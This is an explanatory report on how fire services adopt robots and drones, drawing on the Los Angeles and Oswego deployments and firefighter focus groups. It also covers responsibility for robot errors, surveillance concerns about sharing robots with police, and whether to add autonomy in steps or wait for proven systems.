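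The robot went to its first fire on the day of its press launch in October 2020. After crews had fought the fire in two textile buildings for three hours, their commanders ordered them out and the robot pushed through the doors. A captain told the Daily News that the department wanted the robot for buildings that might collapse and had nobody inside to rescue (Route Fifty, 2020). A commander can apply that rule quickly, and if the building really is empty, the robot does not have to find people, which is the hardest task.

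The robot arrived without any guide to when and how to use it, so Assistant Chief Wade White had a team of firefighters write one. A month later, it drove into a burning basement in Alhambra that no firefighter could enter, put thousands of gallons of water on the fire, sucked foam into its engine and broke down. The department and the manufacturer then designed a higher air intake. In November 2023, a fire under a Los Angeles freeway was too dangerous for the robot to enter for several hours, and firefighters with hoses had to hold the fire in the meantime, according to *Thermite® RS3 Assists Interior Fire Fight on Los Angeles Freeway* (2023) by the manufacturer, Howe & Howe.

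Oswego County, in New York State, has about 117,000 residents and cannot keep a robotics crew on duty around the clock. It used a state criminal justice grant to buy the same model of robot dog as New York's, and six sheriff's deputies have trained to operate it. Boston Dynamics' *Oswego County Uses Spot to Help Keep First Responders and the Community* describes a fire at an aluminium plant in September 2025. Commanders had withdrawn their crews, and around midnight an official rang the county's robotics coordinator, John McGraw, to ask whether the dog was available. It went in to find the hottest areas so that crews could aim their water there, and McGraw used it for several more days to check for smouldering. Boston Dynamics makes the robot and had good reason to choose a success. Still, the dog was useful in a place with a small budget, partly because the sheriff's office also used it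 several times that year.

### Why a working robot stays in the truck

Set-up time matters most at the start of an incident, when a few minutes can decide the outcome. Under New York's second-alarm rule, drones usually arrive after a fire has grown. To get drones to fires sooner, some cities now keep them in docking stations. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, a drone can launch in as little as 20 seconds and show firefighters the scene before they commit equipment (FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026)). Tucson, Arizona, expects its drones on scene within two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). A dock doesn't help a ground robot that has to cross the city by road, so that kind of robot suits fires that last for hours, like the one in Oswego.

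A robot costs a fire service more than its purchase price. Added equipment more than tripled the price of each of New York's robot dogs, and Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Intelligent Robots* lists maintenance and storage space as further obstacles. The donations in Los Angeles and the grant in Oswego covered the purchase, but a service has to pay for batteries and repairs every year. Services can spread these costs by sharing equipment. Oswego and the Syracuse police have the same model and lend each other equipment and batteries. The Massachusetts Department of Fire Services' *DFS Adds New Interior Drone Resources to Support Fire/Rescue Operations* describes a state team that supports local departments with equipment that many "need occasionally but few can afford to purchase".

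A shortage of operators and the loss of skill between uses are harder to solve together. Suppose a service needs its robot six times a year, at random times, and four shifts cover the work equally (invented numbers):

| Operators | Calls with an operator on duty | Real uses per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 2, on different shifts | 3 of 6 | 1.5 a year |
| 4, one on each shift | 6 of 6 | 1.5 a year |
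| 12, three on each shift | 6 of 6 | one every two years |

If a service has only two trained operators, the robot stays in the truck half the time. Having twelve covers holidays and illness, but each of them hardly ever uses the robot. Neither arrangement gives operators enough practice on real calls, so they have to get it in training. In *FDNY training other agencies how to respond to emergencies with drones, robots* (Carlo, 2025), New York's fire commissioner says his crews drill every day. A volunteer service can't do that, but it could use the robot for routine work, such as checking a burnt building for hot spots, or rely on a regional team that gets more calls.

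Even a well-staffed robot can sit idle if it is unclear who has the authority to use it. In New York, a dispatch rule brings the drones, but at the garage the robotics team suggested using the robot dog. Without that team nearby, the commander might not have thought of it. According to Petrillo, South Metro Fire Rescue in Colorado has written drones into its response plan for the types of incident where they help. A plan also needs to cover stopping a robot. It seems sensible that only the incident commander should be able to order a robot in, through the unit's officer, but that anyone at the scene should be able to stop it if they see danger. The mayor would then have to go through the commander to ask for a better view.

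Extra footage can also go unstudied, and even if every chief has the feed on a phone, they may all miss a sagging beam. New York relies on the unit's officer to notice such things. A small crew that can't spare an officer can use the robot to answer a narrower question, such as which part of the roof is hottest, and leave the rest of the footage until later.

Firefighters seem less afraid of being replaced by robots than outsiders might expect, though the evidence is thin. Those in the focus groups described below said they did not fear it and saw robots as tools. White met resistance in Los Angeles but attributed it to a general dislike of change. Sales pitches could still create the fear. One drone consultant told Petrillo that one person can operate a drone that does the work of three or four, and a city short of money could take that as a reason to cut crews. A chief who wants firefighters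 to help improve a robot should tell them beforehand whether it will affect staffing.

### What firefighters said about robot swarms

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that follow simple rules and react only to what is near them, without a central controller. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues ran focus groups with 23 people, six from one British service, four from another and 13 from a Spanish station. The researchers showed them four imagined uses for a swarm, from mapping a burning building to putting out a forest fire, and gave them the same questionnaire before and after the discussion.

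| Question | Answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| How useful could robots be? | 20 of 23 said very or extremely useful |
| How likely would you be to accept their help? | 22 of 23 said very or extremely likely |
| How many robots would be most useful? | 10 chose many, 9 a few, 1 only one |
| How much autonomy should they have? | 15 chose semi-autonomous |
| When should fire services join the design? | 16 said from the very beginning, 6 from the testing stage |

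More than half wanted robots for gathering information, such as locating victims or mapping a building. Far fewer wanted them to clear a path, put out a fire or carry people out. They worried about knock-on effects, such as a robot opening a window, which could feed the fire with fresh air.

To earn firefighters' trust, robots would have to be quick to learn, set up and maintain. They would have to stay out of people's way, keep firefighters safe and report only clear, relevant facts. Their data would need to be accurate, and the service would have to store it with timestamps for later investigations. Data from New York's robot dog at the garage was not stored this way.

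One participant warned that a single failure would permanently end the case for using a robot. Experience in Los Angeles suggests that crews may be more forgiving. The city's robot broke down within a month and sceptics in the department pointed to the failure, but the city was still using a firefighting robot in 2026. That breakdown did not hurt or mislead anyone, however, and crews might not give another chance to a robot that reported an occupied room as empty.

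The answers come from people who agreed to spend time with robotics researchers, ten of them at a robotics laboratory, so they were probably keener on robots than their colleagues. None had worked with a swarm. Only three preferred many robots before the session, and the rise to ten may only show that the researchers explained their subject well. The wish to join the design early is more convincing because it barely changed during the session. Experience in Los Angeles also supports early involvement. After delivery, firefighters there had their robot's V-shaped front blade replaced with a straight one that would push debris aside better, a change they could have requested during the design.

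### Who answers when a robot causes harm

Suppose a robot searches a smoky flat and misses a man under a blanket. The operator reports the flat as clear, the commander sends the crew upstairs, and the man dies. Duca and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often confuse in such a case. Responsibility is a moral, professional or legal duty to act properly. Accountability means that others judge someone's performance against a standard and can impose consequences. Liability is the legal obligation to follow the rules and compensate for damage.

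A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask what each party knew and could have changed in time. The last column applies this test to the case of the man in the flat.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directions to the robot and the report to the commander | Saying "clear" when the robot had only detected nothing |
| Incident commander | Whether the robot goes in and what the crew does with its findings | Ending the search without a person checking, if someone was free to check |
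| Fire service | Purchase, trials, training and staffing | Never testing the robot on people under blankets, or leaving the operator with too many other jobs |
| Manufacturer | Software, warnings and updates | Hiding a known weakness, or changing the detector in an update without telling the service |

Several of them may share the blame, and the same question applies if a robot injures someone. If a robot pins a resident against a wall because its stop button has failed, the operator who pressed the button in time is not to blame.

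The firefighters in the focus groups wanted a person to be responsible for what happens at an incident. That gives the public someone to question, but it can be unfair to that person. An operator who supervises three robots and has two seconds to stop one of them has little real control, even if the plan names them as responsible. The service should answer for this arrangement because it chose it.

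Some errors are invisible to everyone at the scene. Duca and colleagues give the example of irregular migrants who are missing from official databases. Software that uses those records to predict where people are might overlook their building, and neither the operator nor the commander would see why. Only the manufacturer and the service could have found the gap, because they chose the data and accepted the system.

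It is also possible that everyone acted reasonably and the man still died, because no detector finds everybody. The service should still explain the death to his family and publish what it has learned. Who pays depends on the country's law, and Duca and colleagues expect liability for autonomous systems to need a lot more thought.

One participant called autonomous firefighting a "corporate risk" that the service would not accept. He imagined the headlines if firefighters stood outside while robots got it wrong, even if the robots had worked a thousand times before. Fire services depend on public confidence, so they have to take this risk seriously. But deaths that a robot could have prevented rarely make headlines about robots, so a service that reasons this way overlooks them. A service should also record its reasons when it decides against using a robot, so that it can answer for that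 decision.

### Surveillance and police use

Many New Yorkers first knew the robot dog as a police machine. The police department leased one under the previous mayor but gave it up after an outcry over its use in public housing. One politician told Fox 5 New York's *FDNY robot dog hits street* that residents there might already mistrust the police. In April 2023, a week before the garage collapsed, the police announced that they would spend $750,000 on two robot dogs. Matthews (2023) quotes a campaigner who objected to the expense when city agencies lacked the staff to get people food stamps.

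The critics mostly accepted the rescue work. Donna Lieberman of the New York Civil Liberties Union called a robot "appropriate in situations like this" but wanted openness about machines that can collect large amounts of private data. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an anti-surveillance group, thought the fire department might have sound uses for the robot dogs but objected to the mayor using those to justify the police's dogs. In *Mayor Adams*, Cahn also pointed out that Dallas police had once used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver a bomb, and that no New York law prevented arming robots.

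In 2022, before the robot dogs' first emergency, the fire department said they would collect only information about hazards (Firehouse's *FDNY to Deploy Robotic Dogs*). It tested yellow dogs instead of police blue ones, and the one at the garage had a Dalmatian's spots, but residents can't tell from a robot's markings who may see its video. A week after the collapse, Mayor Eric Adams promised that the machines would not be intrusive and that the city would use them only in limited circumstances. But his list of those circumstances also included hostage incidents and searches for evidence, which are police work.

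Smaller services have a stronger reason to share a robot with the police, because sharing pays for the robot and keeps its operators in practice. Oswego's robot dog enters homes where suspects have barricaded themselves. The drones in Sterling Heights help find fleeing suspects as well as assess fires. A resident who sees one overhead can't tell which job it is doing, and someone who fears the police may hide from a robot sent to rescue them. No study described here measures how often that happens.

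A fire service would answer its critics better with written rules than with assurances. The rules can set out which calls justify a flight, who may watch, how long the service keeps the video and when the police may have it. A public log of flights would let outsiders check that the service follows them. Not recording at all, as at the garage, protects privacy but leaves reviewers and bereaved families without evidence they need. A fire service could keep recordings from real incidents for a fixed period, under its own control, and delete all other recordings. The focus groups also wanted services to teach the public what to expect from a rescue robot. Those lessons would be more believable if they included these rules.

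### Adopting autonomy in steps or waiting for proven systems

A service can add autonomy in steps, as Chiou and colleagues advised after the nuclear exercise in Germany. The best argument for this is that some faults appear only in use. Nobody in Los Angeles seems to have foreseen that foam would choke the robot, and a department that waited for a proven machine would have relied on someone else to discover the problem. Early users also train operators, develop dispatch rules and record what the robot can do. Each year that a service waits, people go into places where a robot could have gone.

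The case for waiting is strongest where a mistake would affect people who never agreed to a trial. An example from Seattle involves software rather than a robot. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo warned the city's fire department that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. The department did not address the warning, and in 2023 it began using AI on live emergency medical calls. Experts have since called for it to suspend the system until a public evaluation is done. Waiting can also save money, as New York's cumbersome robots of 2014 suggest, and a small service has few training hours to spend on a machine it may soon replace.

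But if every service waits for proof, no robot will be tested in a real fire. Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* describes a student-built autonomous firefighter that had not yet been used in one, though it cost around $40,000 to $50,000, far less than the robot in Los Angeles. Results from a large city may also not hold in a small one, so even a cautious service will have to run some trials of its own.

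Whether to adopt a robot now or wait depends largely on whether the service can learn from failures without anyone getting hurt. If a robot breaks down in an empty warehouse that is about to collapse, the failure only costs money, so there is little reason to wait. If a robot decides which rooms people need not search, the service can learn from its failures in exercises and have a person check every room at real incidents until the robot's record is good enough. Field assessments are an inexpensive way to start. *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (Newsroom America, October 2026) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security had brought responders to El Paso, Texas, to try out a robot dog and the radio networks it might need inside buildings.

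Increasing a robot's autonomy in steps carries a risk, because each step looks small and a service can reach full autonomy without ever deciding to. Before each step, the service should write down which results would justify the next one and which would return the robot to the previous level. Someone other than the programme's champion should judge whether the robot has met those criteria.
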